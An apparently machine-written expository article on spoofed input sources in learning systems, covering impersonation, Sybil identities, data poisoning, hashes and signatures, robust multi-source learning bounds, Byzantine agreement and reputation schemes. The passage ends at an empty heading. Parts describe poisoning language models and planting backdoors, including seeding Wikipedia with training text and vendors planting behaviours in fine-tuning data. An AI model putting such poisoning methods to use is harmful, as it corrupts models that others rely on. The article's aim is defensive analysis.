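# Spoofed input sources in learning systems: impersonated data providers, misdirected penalties and source authentication

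## Sources, feedback and the ways an origin can be forged

A learning system, such as a spam filter or a large language model, is a program whose behaviour depends on data it has taken in. Most such systems use data from outside suppliers, and their operators rarely have the time or means to check every item, so they judge items by their source instead. Spoofing exploits this by sending input under another source's name, address or other mark of origin. The spoofer either benefits from the trust that source has earned or shifts blame onto it.

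A source is the person, organisation, device or program that an input comes from. The operator relies on a source label, which is the system's record of that source and may be false. The label might be a username, a web address, a sensor's serial number or the name attached to a cryptographic key.

### How input gets in

In supervised learning, developers give a training algorithm a large set of examples, each with a label giving the right answer, such as "spam" or "not spam". The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions fit the labels. These labels are unrelated to source labels, though an attacker may want to falsify both. The examples and their labels often come from different sources. For example, a company may collect images from the web and pay contractors to label them.

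Language models take in data in stages. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes pre-training on huge, only partly curated collections of internet text, then fine-tuning on much smaller sets of instructions and responses, then a stage in which people judge the model's answers and developers train it towards the answers those people preferred. The smaller sets are easier to influence. Many systems also fetch documents from the web or a company database while in use, so outside text keeps arriving after training ends.

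In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, each train a copy of the model on their own data. They send the resulting model updates to a server but keep the raw data. The server combines the updates, usually by some form of averaging, and returns an improved model. Keeping the raw data with the clients is good for privacy, but it means the server can inspect only a long list of numbers and an identifier from each client.

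Feedback consists of the ratings, votes, comparisons or reports that a system uses to adjust its behaviour or its trust in a source. The US National Security Agency and five partner agencies advise operators to protect user feedback to the same standard as training data (NSA, 2025). An abuse report comes from one source and is about another, so a forger can lie about who is complaining as well as about what happened.

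Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly or sends malicious updates to a federated server. Neither requires a forged origin. A contractor, for example, can mislabel a thousand images under his own name. Much of the poisoning literature assumes an attacker who already controls part of the training set, and spoofing is one way to gain that control.

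### What operators do with a source label

They use it to admit input, to weight it and to assign blame.

The simplest use of a source label is to decide whether to admit data. The NSA advises taking data only from authoritative sources, as far as possible, but in practice this is a rule about labels, so a convincing false label satisfies it. Labels also help determine how much weight an input gets. Some systems keep a reputation weight for each source, which sets how much influence its input has and rises or falls with its record. Others give every account one vote, which is also a weighting and assumes that each account belongs to a different person.

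The NSA recommends that operators keep a signed, append-only ledger of changes to their data, partly so that they can later identify the sources of maliciously modified material. Such a ledger stops anyone from changing past entries undetected, but it also preserves any false name entered at the start.

Suppose a flood-forecasting service takes readings from twenty river gauges, gives them equal weight at first, and halves a gauge's weight each time its reading proves badly wrong. An attacker sends three bad readings in the name of one gauge. The service admits the first because the gauge is a known source, and counts it at full weight because the gauge has a clean record. After the third, the gauge's genuine readings count for an eighth of what they did, although its owner did not send the bad ones. This is a misdirected penalty, a loss of weight, access or standing that a source suffers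 for input or conduct that was not its own.

### Four ways to forge an origin

The attacker can use someone else's name or address, for example by sending the flood service a reading labelled with a neighbour's gauge number. This works wherever the receiving system accepts the stated origin without checking it.

The attacker can take over a real account or domain. For example, they can buy a domain that its owner let expire and serve new pictures from links that a published dataset still lists. A check on the address alone will pass, because the address is genuine and only who controls it has changed.

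An attacker can invent many identities, as when one seller opens two hundred customer accounts and has them all praise the same product. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this attack and distinguished an entity, which is a real participant in a network, from an identity, which is how that participant appears to others. One entity can have several identities. Many systems use redundancy to protect themselves, asking several participants to do the same job so that no single bad one can do much harm. This protection fails if several of those participants are the same entity. In the flood example, someone who registers twenty new gauges at full weight holds half the total weight without impersonating anyone.

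Finally, the attacker can get an honest source to pass on tampered material. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text at known times, and NSA describes how someone could edit a page just before a snapshot, so that the copy keeps the edit even if volunteers soon remove it from the live page. Hershkovitz describes a case involving a state interest, in which the Russian-linked Pravda network placed manipulated content in open reference sites, including several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may later collect it as training text. The source label "Wikipedia" is correct in such a case, but developers can't infer from it who wrote the text.

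These categories overlap in some cases. For example, someone who buys an expired domain takes over one source, the website, and thereby causes an honest source, the dataset's curator, to direct users to changed files.

### Unchanged, authentic, true

People who discuss data security often confuse whether data is unchanged, who sent it and whether it is true, and the word "authentic" adds to the confusion. Specialists make this mistake too. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, write that authenticating datasets, software and models ensures the "veracity" of the final results. But the procedure they describe checks a signature and then a hash. If the creator of a dataset signed false data, both checks pass and the results are wrong.

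A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, for example 256 bits. Anyone can compute it, and the same file always yields the same value. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) defines it as a function for which nobody should be able, in practice, to find an input that produces a value chosen in advance, or two different inputs that produce the same value.

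1. The publisher computes the hash of the dataset and posts the value.
2. The recipient downloads the dataset and computes the hash again.
3. If the values differ, the file has changed, by attack or by accident. If they match, the recipient has the file that the publisher hashed.

A hash shows only whether data has changed since someone computed the hash, and only if the posted value is the right one. An attacker who controls the web page can replace both the dataset and the value, and the comparison will still succeed. Stokes and colleagues observed that training data is widely distributed with weak authentication, rarely more than an MD5 hash posted on a website. MD5 is an old hash function, and researchers have long known how to produce collisions for it.

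A digital signature closes part of that gap by bringing in a secret.

1. The signer generates a pair of mathematically related keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. To sign a dataset, the signer's software typically computes its hash and then combines the hash with the private key. The output is the signature.
3. The recipient feeds the dataset, the signature and the public key into a checking algorithm. The check succeeds only if the data is the same as when the signer signed it and the signature came from the matching private key.

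The recipient still has to know whose key it is. Usually a trusted body, the certification authority, issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the public key belongs to a particular owner. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, a digital signature then assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards.

As evidence of origin, though, a signature identifies only the key that was used. Anyone who steals a private key can sign as its owner, so NIST makes the security of the whole scheme depend on keeping that key secret. The same standard lists another service, non-repudiation, which lets a third party confirm that a message came from the holder of a particular key. This helps to assign blame, but if the key was stolen, its owner has to rebut what looks like proof that they signed the message.

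A signature check stops only some of the four kinds of forgery. Someone who types another source's name fails the check because they have no key. Someone who takes over an account or a domain may also have obtained the key. The buyer of an expired domain does not get the old owner's signing key, but can usually obtain a new certificate for the web address. A Sybil attacker passes the check, because making a new key pair takes almost no effort. Douceur noted that a hash of a public key makes an unforgeable identity, and that earlier research had concentrated on making identities persistent and hard to forge, with less attention to whether two of them belong to different parties. When an honest source passes on tampered material, the signature is valid because the source did sign it.

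*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) proposes signing each training example together with its label, so that a later change to either one makes the check fail. The paper acknowledges that an attacker can still alter an image before it reaches the labellers, or take a job as a labeller and supply wrong answers. Both attacks affect only new data, so the operator can go back to an earlier version. Sending each example to several labellers also makes the bad labeller's task harder, provided the labellers are different people.

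Neither technique can establish whether content is true. According to NSA guidance, signed metadata for images and video gives context about where a file came from but cannot by itself show whether the content is "true". Missing or failed authentication does not show that content is false, either. An anonymous report can be accurate, and a picture may fail its hash check only because a program resized it.

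Signatures can also become less secure as attacks on the mathematics behind them improve. In December 2026, after an NSA warning about unspecified AI-driven discoveries, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certification authorities' signing keys based on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer interviewed for *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), saw no indication that the browser makers believe P-256 can be broken in practice today. A joint government statement, covered in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, also found no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography but urged faster upgrades.

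### What the attacker wants, and what evidence can show

The most studied aim is to corrupt the model. NIST divides these attacks into attacks on availability, which make the model broadly useless, and attacks on integrity, which make it produce the outputs the attacker wants. An integrity attack may target a few chosen cases or plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers the wrong answer whenever it appears in the input. Other attackers want to influence a system without breaking it. For example, a seller who inflates his own ratings needs the recommendation service to keep working and stay popular.

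The remaining aim is to have a rival penalised. Harm to a fellow contributor does not fit comfortably under any of NIST's three headings for attacks on predictive models, the third of which is privacy, though at a stretch it could count as an integrity violation. Someone who sends bad data in a competitor's name needs the system to detect it, whereas a poisoner hopes that nobody notices the bad data. A more sensitive detector may therefore help this attacker, unless the operator can also tell who sent the data.

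A proof establishes what an attacker can or cannot do under stated assumptions, but not how often anyone tries. Douceur deliberately made his model network friendly to honest participants, which strengthens his negative results. Controlled experiments measure success rates, but the results can depend heavily on how much access the experimenters give the attacker. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attacks that always worked with full knowledge of the target model worked a third of the time or less with imperfect knowledge. Only field evidence can show that someone with a motive has carried out an attack. That evidence is bound to be incomplete, because a successful forgery is recorded under the wrong name. The count also depends on definitions. Raff and colleagues left out Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to produce racist messages in 2016, because it involved human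 effort alone, while Hershkovitz lists it among four representative cases of poisoning. Testing a defence shows only that it stopped the attacks the testers thought of. NIST cautions that developers adopt many machine-learning defences because they appear to work, without proof, and that new techniques may defeat them. Cryptographic checks have firmer foundations for the narrow tasks of detecting changes to data and verifying its origin, so testing them is more useful for learning about lost keys, careless installation and cost.

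## Theory: what a learner gains from knowing who sent what

Learning theory shows that if an attacker controls a fixed share of a training set, a learner without source labels cannot reduce its error below a certain floor, however much data it collects. A learner that knows which source sent each example can often get below that floor, as long as the source labels are accurate.

### One dataset and no source labels

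In the standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner picks a hypothesis, or prediction rule, from a fixed class. The risk of a hypothesis is its expected error on new data. A class is PAC-learnable if, with enough examples, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the lowest risk in the class, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

If an adversary corrupts a constant share α of the examples, no learner can guarantee an error arbitrarily close to zero. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, restate two classic limits. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that if the adversary gets to alter each example with probability α, no learner can guarantee an error below α/(1−α). Bshouty and colleagues showed in 2002 that this minimum rises to 2α if the adversary can read the whole dataset before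 choosing which examples to alter. With α = 0.1, the two minimums are about 0.11 and 0.2.

A small example shows where these numbers come from. Suppose a spam filter has to choose between two rules that differ only on email from one mailing list, which makes up a ninth of all email. An adversary can replace 100 of 1,000 training examples, but those 100 are picked at random. The remaining 900 include about 100 correctly labeled messages from the mailing list, so the adversary submits 100 more with the wrong label. The learner now sees equal support for both rules, and it would see the same if the other rule were correct, so it can only guess. A wrong guess means an error of one ninth. An adversary who can choose which examples to alter can do this with a mailing list that makes up a fifth of all email, by changing the labels on 100 of its 200 messages. More data doesn't help if the adversary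 controls the same share of it, because the support for each rule grows equally.

Both limits describe the worst case, in which the data happens to suit the attacker. On other data the same adversary may do much less harm.

### Many sources, some of them corrupt

Konstantinov and colleagues asked what changes when the data comes from N sources with m examples each. They assume every honest source draws its examples independently from the same distribution. The adversary sees all the datasets, knows the learning algorithm and can completely rewrite a fraction α of the datasets.

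They considered two versions of this adversary. The fixed-set adversary controls particular sources regardless of their data, as when hackers have broken into the systems of certain members of a joint project. The flexible-set adversary reads all the data first, then chooses which sources to rewrite, up to a limit. It is stronger because it can replace the honest datasets that would most hinder its attack.

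Their main theorem (Theorem 1) holds when α is below one half. It concerns the excess risk, which is the gap between the learner's risk and the lowest risk in the class. Against a fixed-set adversary, and leaving out the parameters that set the confidence level, some learner has an excess risk of at most

2·s((1−α)Nm) + 6α·s(m)

with high probability. Here s(n) is the uniform convergence rate. It bounds how far any hypothesis's average error on n honest examples can stray from its true risk. It goes to zero as n grows, and for many common classes it shrinks like 1/√n.

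The first term is the ordinary error from having a finite amount of data, calculated on all the honest examples together. It would remain even if the operator knew which sources were honest. The second term is the error due to corruption, and is proportional to the share of corrupt sources times the error of learning from one source alone. Both terms vanish as m grows, so the floor disappears. The flexible-set bound has the same two terms, but the first is larger because the guarantee has to cover every possible choice of honest sources. When s(n) shrinks like 1/√n, the error due to corruption falls as α/√m for a fixed set and as α^(1/4)/√m for a flexible one. Konstantinov and colleagues believe that the fourth root is an artefact of their proof.

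Suppose 20 sources have 10,000 examples each and s(n) is exactly 1/√n. An honest source that trains alone has a bound of 2·s(m), or 0.02. The bound for learning together is about 0.008 if one source is corrupt and about 0.02 if five are, so by this bound honest sources gain nothing from cooperating when five are corrupt. Konstantinov and colleagues claim a benefit for honest participants only when α is reasonably small.

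The learner in the proof works in three steps.

1. For each pair of datasets, it finds the hypothesis whose average errors on the two differ most. That difference is the distance between the datasets.
2. It marks a source as trusted if its dataset lies within a set threshold of at least half of the others.
3. It trains in the usual way on all the data from trusted sources.

Honest datasets come from one distribution, so they get closer together as m grows, and they all pass if most sources are honest. A corrupt dataset can pass only if it is close to at least half of the others, which must include at least one honest dataset. Every hypothesis then performs about as well on it as on honest data, so including it does little harm. The learner doesn't need to know α. But the result doesn't account for computing time, and the first step searches the whole class of hypotheses, which may not be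 feasible for a large neural network.

The source labels are essential here. Merging all the datasets before training is common practice, but it discards these labels. Konstantinov and colleagues proved (Theorem 2) that a fixed-set adversary can then push the risk above α/(8(1−α)) with a probability of more than 1/20, for some distribution on which a perfect hypothesis exists. With five corrupt sources out of 20, that threshold is about 0.04, and more data does not reduce it. The adversary controls the same datasets as before, and the only change is that the learner no longer knows which examples came from the same source.

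Each source also has to supply enough data. Theorem 3 shows that for any learner, there is a distribution on which a fixed-set adversary can push the risk above α/(8m), again with a probability of more than 1/20. This bound doesn't depend on the number of sources, so if the corrupt share stays constant, recruiting more sources of the same size will never bring the risk down to zero. With only one example per source, the source labels no longer group any examples together. The lower bound falls as 1/m and the upper bound as 1/√m, so there is still a gap between them.

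### Batches too small to learn from alone

A phone keyboard that predicts the next word learns from millions of people, none of whom types enough to train it alone. Qiao and Valiant (2017) studied this kind of problem in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. The goal is to estimate the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes, such as possible next words. Each source sends a batch of k samples. A share ε of the sources is malicious and can send anything, even after seeing the honest batches. (The previous theorems used α for ε and m for k.) The honest sources may differ slightly, but each draws from a distribution within distance η of the target. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is at most 2.

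Qiao and Valiant's algorithm achieves an error of order η + ε/√k. They also proved that no algorithm can reliably get below 2η + ε/√(2k), even with infinitely many batches. With ε = 0.1, k = 100 and identical honest sources, the achievable error is about 0.01, up to constants, and the lower limit is about 0.007. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) shows with a two-outcome example that, without the batch structure, an adversary can force an error of at least ε, which is 0.1 in this case. Knowing which samples came in the same batch therefore reduces the error about tenfold here.

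The factor of √k comes from the variation among honest batches. Suppose 1,000 people each toss the same fair coin 100 times and report the results, and 100 of them lie. An honest person's share of heads typically differs from 50% by about 5 percentage points. If every liar reports 55 heads, none of them looks odd, but the overall share of heads moves from 50% to 50.5%, an error of 0.01 when the changes in heads and tails are added. If they all report 100 heads, they could move it to 55%, but their batches stand out and the learner can drop them. With longer batches, the honest shares vary less, so liars can't shift the result as far without standing out.

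Qiao and Valiant's algorithm is impractical because its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes and their proof requires ε to be below 1/900. Jain and Orlitsky found a polynomial-time algorithm that needs no more batches than necessary and whose error is within a factor of about √log(1/ε) of the lower limit. Their proof covers ε up to 0.4. For a given set of outcomes, the algorithm compares each batch's frequency with the median across batches and gives a corruption score to batches that stray too far. It then deletes batches at random, with higher-scoring batches more likely to be deleted, until the total score is low. Each batch it deletes is malicious with a probability of at least 0.95. In *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) independently developed other efficient algorithms, which need far fewer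 samples when the designer knows something about the shape of the distribution.

However, Jain and Orlitsky's theorem has an explicit factor of 100, which makes its guarantee weak unless batches are very large. At ε = 0.1 and k = 100, it guarantees only that the error is below about 1.5, on a scale that ends at 2. Batches need roughly 23,000 samples before the guarantee beats the 0.1 that applies without batches. The algorithm did much better in simulations, where it came close to an ideal learner given a list of the malicious batches, even when nearly half of the batches were malicious. Those results cover only the attacks that Jain and Orlitsky simulated.

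### What forged labels do to the guarantees

All these results assume that the learner knows which examples came together. One of Jain and Orlitsky's examples is using several long texts, some misattributed, to estimate how often an author uses certain words. In their framework a misattributed text is a corrupt batch, and it does limited harm while such texts are few. The same reasoning can be applied to deliberate impersonation, but this is an inference from the theorems, and the papers contain no analysis of spoofing.

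If an attacker impersonates an honest source, that source has to count as corrupt, because the theorems require honest data to reach the learner unchanged. The guarantee also requires honest sources to outnumber corrupt ones. If five of 20 sources are malicious and can also write under five other sources' names, ten sources count as corrupt and ten as honest, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Learning can then fail completely. If the attackers fill all 11 datasets from one false distribution, each has ten close neighbours among the other 19, and the filter in Konstantinov and colleagues' proof accepts it. Each honest dataset has only eight and is rejected, so the learner trains only on forgeries. A better filter would not help because, as Qiao and Valiant note, once half of the sources are corrupt, a learner can't tell the true distribution from one that the adversary has chosen.

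This example assumes that the attackers can replace the impersonated sources' data. If they can only add to it, the genuine data still arrives under the same name, and the attackers may have to send much more data to outweigh it.

With only three forged names, eight sources are corrupt and the guarantee still holds. But in the earlier case of 10,000 examples per source, the bound rises from about 0.02 to 0.03, which is worse than an honest source could expect on its own.

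The single-dataset limit returns if an attacker can alter a small part of every source. Suppose the attacker replaces one example in ten in each of the 20 datasets. No source is then honest in the theorem's sense, and comparing the sources reveals nothing because they all contain the same mixture. In the spam example, every source would show as many wrong answers as right ones for the mailing list. The floor is again 0.11, with or without labels, and larger datasets do not lower it.

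*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) analyses attackers who control some of the data providers and alter only part of what those providers send. If the learner already has a constant chance of error, such an attacker can always increase the learner's average error on a chosen test case. The increase is at least proportional to the share of providers controlled multiplied by the share of their data altered. This product is the same whether the attacker alters all the data from a tenth of the providers or a tenth of the data from every provider. But when honest sources share a distribution, only the first attack leaves clean datasets for the learner to find.

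An attacker who can edit the source labels could also do harm without writing any new data. Shuffling the labels at random spreads the bad examples from five malicious sources evenly over all 20 names, which leaves every learner in the same position as one that merged the datasets. A curator who accidentally mixes up the source column would have the same effect.

Source authentication can protect the guarantee by keeping the number of corrupt sources at five. It doesn't help if all 20 sources honestly copy the same tampered web page.

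In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to language models and state the assumption about labels openly. They consider a company that buys fine-tuning data from several vendors. They assume that the company knows which vendor supplied each example, and that more vendors teach the desired skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour. Their method fine-tunes a separate model on each vendor's data, and these models then write new training answers together. In the simplest version, the method gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it, then rescales these values to add up to one. Finally, it trains a fresh model on the new answers.

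In one test, two sources both taught a model to end its replies with a joke, and each also taught it a different opening word. The final model kept the jokes and largely lost the opening words. In another test, the method preserved the model's skill at classifying user requests while reducing the unsafe medical advice it had learned in fine-tuning. Averaging the models gives less protection, because if one of two models makes a token more likely, the average keeps half of that increase. The lowest-probability rule blocks the increase, but a vendor who could plant the same behaviour under every other vendor's name would still get it through.

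### When honest sources differ

The least realistic assumption in Konstantinov and colleagues' theorem is that all honest sources draw from the same distribution. Hospitals see different patients and people type differently, so a learner has to tell an unusual honest source from a malicious one. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao for honest sources that agree on the right answers but have different inputs. In that case, a learner can still find a good rule for each source but cannot robustly learn a single rule for all of them.

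Several recent papers relax the assumption, and most find that differences between honest sources leave an error that more data cannot remove. Qiao and Valiant's lower bound already included such a term, 2η. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm with an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)/k) + η, if the designer knows η in advance.

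Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, extended the analysis from lists of outcomes to models with d parameters. They measure the differences between sources by h, roughly the typical distance between one source's best parameters and the best parameters overall. In the notation used here, no method can guarantee an error of a lower order than

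√(d/(Nk)) + √ε·h + ε/√k.

The first term is the usual error from limited data, and the last is the error from corruption that Qiao and Valiant found. The middle term arises because attackers can pose as honest but unusual sources. A share ε of the sources can be h/√ε from the average without making the overall spread suspicious, and together they shift the average by √ε·h. With ε = 0.1, h = 0.2 and 10,000 samples per source, the middle term is about 0.06, while the last is 0.001. Collecting more data would therefore help little, but reducing the number of corrupt or impersonated sources would help.

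Tian and colleagues also proved that several popular defences, including those that score each source and drop the worst ones, do worse than necessary. In the worst case, corruption adds ε√(d/k) to the error of these defences, which for a model with 10,000 parameters is 100 times the last term above. The researchers' own method filters the sources' suggested updates at each training step. It avoids the extra factor and nearly matches the lower limit over a broad range of conditions, but it assumes that the loss function is convex near its minimum. Tian and colleagues also describe 2026 work by Aliakbarpour and others on estimating averages when some batches are wholly corrupt and the rest are partly so, which is closer to the case of an attacker who writes a little into every source.

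Other papers drop the assumption that sources are equally large or equally likely to be corrupt. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) gives each data point its own probability of corruption, which could suit an operator who can authenticate some suppliers but not others. In *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026) studied sources of unequal size that add noise to protect privacy. They found that the best achievable accuracy depends, up to logarithmic factors, on the most informative group of similar sources. When corruption is common, that group tends to have large batches, and an unlimited supply of small batches may add nothing. This suggests that an impersonator would gain most by using the names of a few large suppliers, but their model doesn't cover that attack because it treats every source as equally likely to be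 corrupt.

Model size also matters. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) recommends keeping each source's data in a separate "sandbox" and combining the results robustly, but estimates that a carefully optimised poison can still outweigh honest data if the model has enough parameters. The threshold is roughly the number of examples per source times the square of the ratio of honest to malicious sources. For 15 honest and five malicious sources with 10,000 examples each, that is about 90,000 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, whereas large language models have billions. This fits Konstantinov and colleagues' theorem, whose bound guarantees little when each source has too few examples for the size of the model.

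## Theory: false identities and penalties under a forged name

Multi-source learning theory measures the harm that corrupt sources do to a learner, but forged input can also harm another source. Suppose a system combines forecasts from three providers, A, B and M. Each forecast has a loss between 0 and 1, depending on its error. The system gives each provider a weight of exp(−0.5 × total recorded loss), and a provider's influence is its share of the total weight. This is the multiplicative weights rule, a standard method in online learning, where a program makes decisions in sequence and sees the result of each before making the next.

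Over ten rounds, A and B each have a loss of 0.1 per round, and M has a loss of 0.2 per round. If M replaces four of A's ten reports with forgeries that have a loss of 1 each, A's total loss becomes 6 × 0.1 + 4 × 1 = 4.6.

| | A | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded loss without forgery | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Share of influence | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| Recorded loss with four forgeries | 4.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
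| Share of influence | 9% | 56% | 34% |

M's share of the influence rises by nearly half, although its forecasts are no better. To reach a 34% share without forgery, M would have had to cut its loss to about 0.09 a round and become the most accurate of the three. B gains more percentage points than M, so an investigator looking for whoever profited might suspect B first. If M also forged four of B's reports, it would have about 65% of the influence.

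The penalty lasts because the formula counts every past loss in full. If all three providers carry on as before, A needs 26 more rounds to catch up with M and never catches up with B. Multiplicative weights still guarantees that the system will do nearly as well as its best provider, but only as measured by the recorded losses.

### Agreement with and without signatures

M succeeds because the system can't tell A's reports from forgeries. Research on unreliable computers shows how much difference it makes to be able to tell them apart. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commanding general who sends an order to his lieutenants. The commander and some of the lieutenants may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

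If the messages are unsigned, no method can withstand m traitors with fewer than 3m + 1 generals. The smallest case has three generals and one traitor. Consider two situations:

1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that his own order was to retreat.
2. The commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports this to Lieutenant 1.

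Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both situations. He has to attack in the first, because the commander is loyal, so he also attacks in the second. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. So in the second situation, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats. Lamport and colleagues warned that informal arguments like this one often go wrong in this field. The rigorous proof is in an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980).

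Lieutenant 1 also cannot tell which of the other two lied, so if he had to punish one of them, he would be guessing.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem when there is only one traitor. The three lieutenants tell each other what they heard, and each follows the majority. If the commander is loyal, the traitor's false report is outvoted two to one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three orders, so they reach the same decision.

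With signed messages, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. This assumes that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature and that anyone can check it. A treacherous Lieutenant 2 can't invent an order to retreat, because it would lack the commander's signature. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants show them to each other and know that he is the traitor. They then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating when orders conflict. With any number of generals, each lieutenant adds his signature to every new order he receives and passes it on. Settling a single order this way can take 3,024 messages with ten generals and three traitors.

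Even the unsigned version assumes that the receiver of a message knows its immediate sender. Lamport and colleagues explained that a faulty computer must be unable to impersonate a working one, which in practice required a fixed line between each pair of machines. The limit of 3m + 1 therefore applies to parties who can lie about what others told them but can't write in another's name. A traitor who could also impersonate a loyal lieutenant would in effect count as two traitors, and the guarantee for four generals would fail.

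A signature doesn't stop someone who has seen a signed message from sending it again. Lamport and colleagues recommended numbering the messages so that no two are identical. Without such numbers, M could resend A's worst genuine report every round with a valid signature.

Agreement also doesn't make the order a good one. If a faulty sensor sends a meaningless reading, the method ensures only that every computer uses it.

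### One party with many keys

Suppose A, B and M now sign and number their reports. M can no longer write as A, but it can generate a new key. A newcomer has no recorded loss, so it starts with a weight of 1, compared with about 0.61 for A and B. If M replaces its old name with one new key, its share of the influence rises from 23% to 45%, and with ten new keys it rises to 89%.

Douceur studied whether participants in a network could prevent this without a trusted body to register identities. The only direct way to show that two identities belong to different parties is to set a task that one party could not do alone. For example, each identity might have to solve a new computational puzzle within a time limit, or store a large amount of data that it cannot compress.

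An attacker with 10,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass such tests as 10,000 participants, because the puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest to solve. The tests also have to take place at the same time, or the attacker can use one computer to pass them one after another and collect identities without limit.

Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets ten identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with very little computing power can present a different identity to each group of ten, which makes 100 identities in a system with 1,000 honest members.

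The agreement results depend on the number of identities, so false identities undermine them. In a network of 100 machines, five attackers with ten identities each hold 50 of the 145 identities, which is more than a third, so unsigned agreement fails. With 20 identities each, they hold more than half, so they would also win any majority vote that followed a signed agreement.

Douceur concluded that a large network needs some central authority, though it may be implicit. One storage system he examined derived each machine's identity partly from its internet address, and so relied on the organisation that allocates addresses. A privacy feature proposed for a newer version of the internet protocol would have removed much of that protection, although the feature was unrelated to the storage system.

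Another response is to give newcomers little trust. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes work by Friedman and Resnick showing that when pseudonyms are easy to obtain, a community has to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient because most of them may be honest. A community can avoid this distrust if pseudonyms are free but nobody can replace theirs.

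### Reputation rules that resist fake identities

If a system can't keep fake identities out, its designer can try to make them useless. In many reputation systems, participants state how far they trust certain others, and a formula uses these statements to give everyone a score. The formula is symmetric if only the pattern of trust matters, so that relabelling the participants changes nobody's score. PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages, is symmetric. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric formula resists Sybil attacks, but that some asymmetric ones do.

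The attacker can exploit symmetry by creating a fake participant for every real one and copying all the trust statements between them. Because the fake network has the same pattern as the real one, a symmetric formula has to give the attacker's copy of the most trusted participant the same score as the original. *Network Economics*, a lecture course (Loiseau, 2016), gives a stronger version of the result, in which no symmetric ranking is safe even if the attacker can add only one fake participant.

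An asymmetric formula can start from a participant whom the operator already trusts. The max-flow method treats each trust statement as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust. A participant's score is the largest flow that can reach them from the trusted starting point. Any flow to the attacker's fake identities must pass through the trust that honest participants placed in the attacker, so no fake can score higher than the attacker could alone.

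However, the attacker can still rise in the ranking by cutting off trust that flows through it to a rival, which lowers the rival's score. PathRank prevents this by ranking participants by the length of their shortest path from the starting point. Anyone whose shortest path runs through the attacker already ranks lower than the attacker, so the attacker gains nothing by cutting that path. Loiseau lists max-flow as protecting scores but not ranks, and PathRank as protecting both.

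These results limit the score of each fake but not the number of fakes. Under max-flow, a thousand fakes can each have the same score as the attacker, which matters if the system also counts votes. Both methods also depend on knowing who made each trust statement. An attacker who can make statements in the name of the trusted starting point can give himself almost any score.

Later researchers disagreed about how much protection to require. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) re-examined a 2011 proof that certain reputation systems cannot prevent highly profitable Sybil attacks. They showed that the result fails under more rigorous definitions and proposed stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

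Designers must also decide whether to count bad ratings. Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012) noted in *Flow-based reputation* that a system that counts only good ratings is safe from slander but can't distinguish a bad participant from an unknown one. A system that relies on bad ratings encourages people with poor records to return under new names. EigenTrust, a well-known method for file-sharing networks, adds up the ratings that one user gives another and treats a negative total as zero. In one of Simone and colleagues' examples, a seller with 900 bad ratings and 100 neutral ones gets the same score from a buyer as a seller with 200 good, 200 bad and 600 neutral ones. Under this rule, complaints forged in the buyer's name could cancel a seller's good ratings but could not lower the seller's score below a stranger's.

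Prost proposes giving each account several separate scores and using the lowest. In simulations, networks of fake accounts lost rank under this rule once they grew beyond a small size, but honest accounts' ranks matched their quality less closely. The rule may make slander easier, because a forger needs to lower only one score. The simulated system also rarely settled criticisms, because the necessary evidence was seldom available. An innocent author might therefore wait a long time to be cleared.

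### Limiting what each account can do

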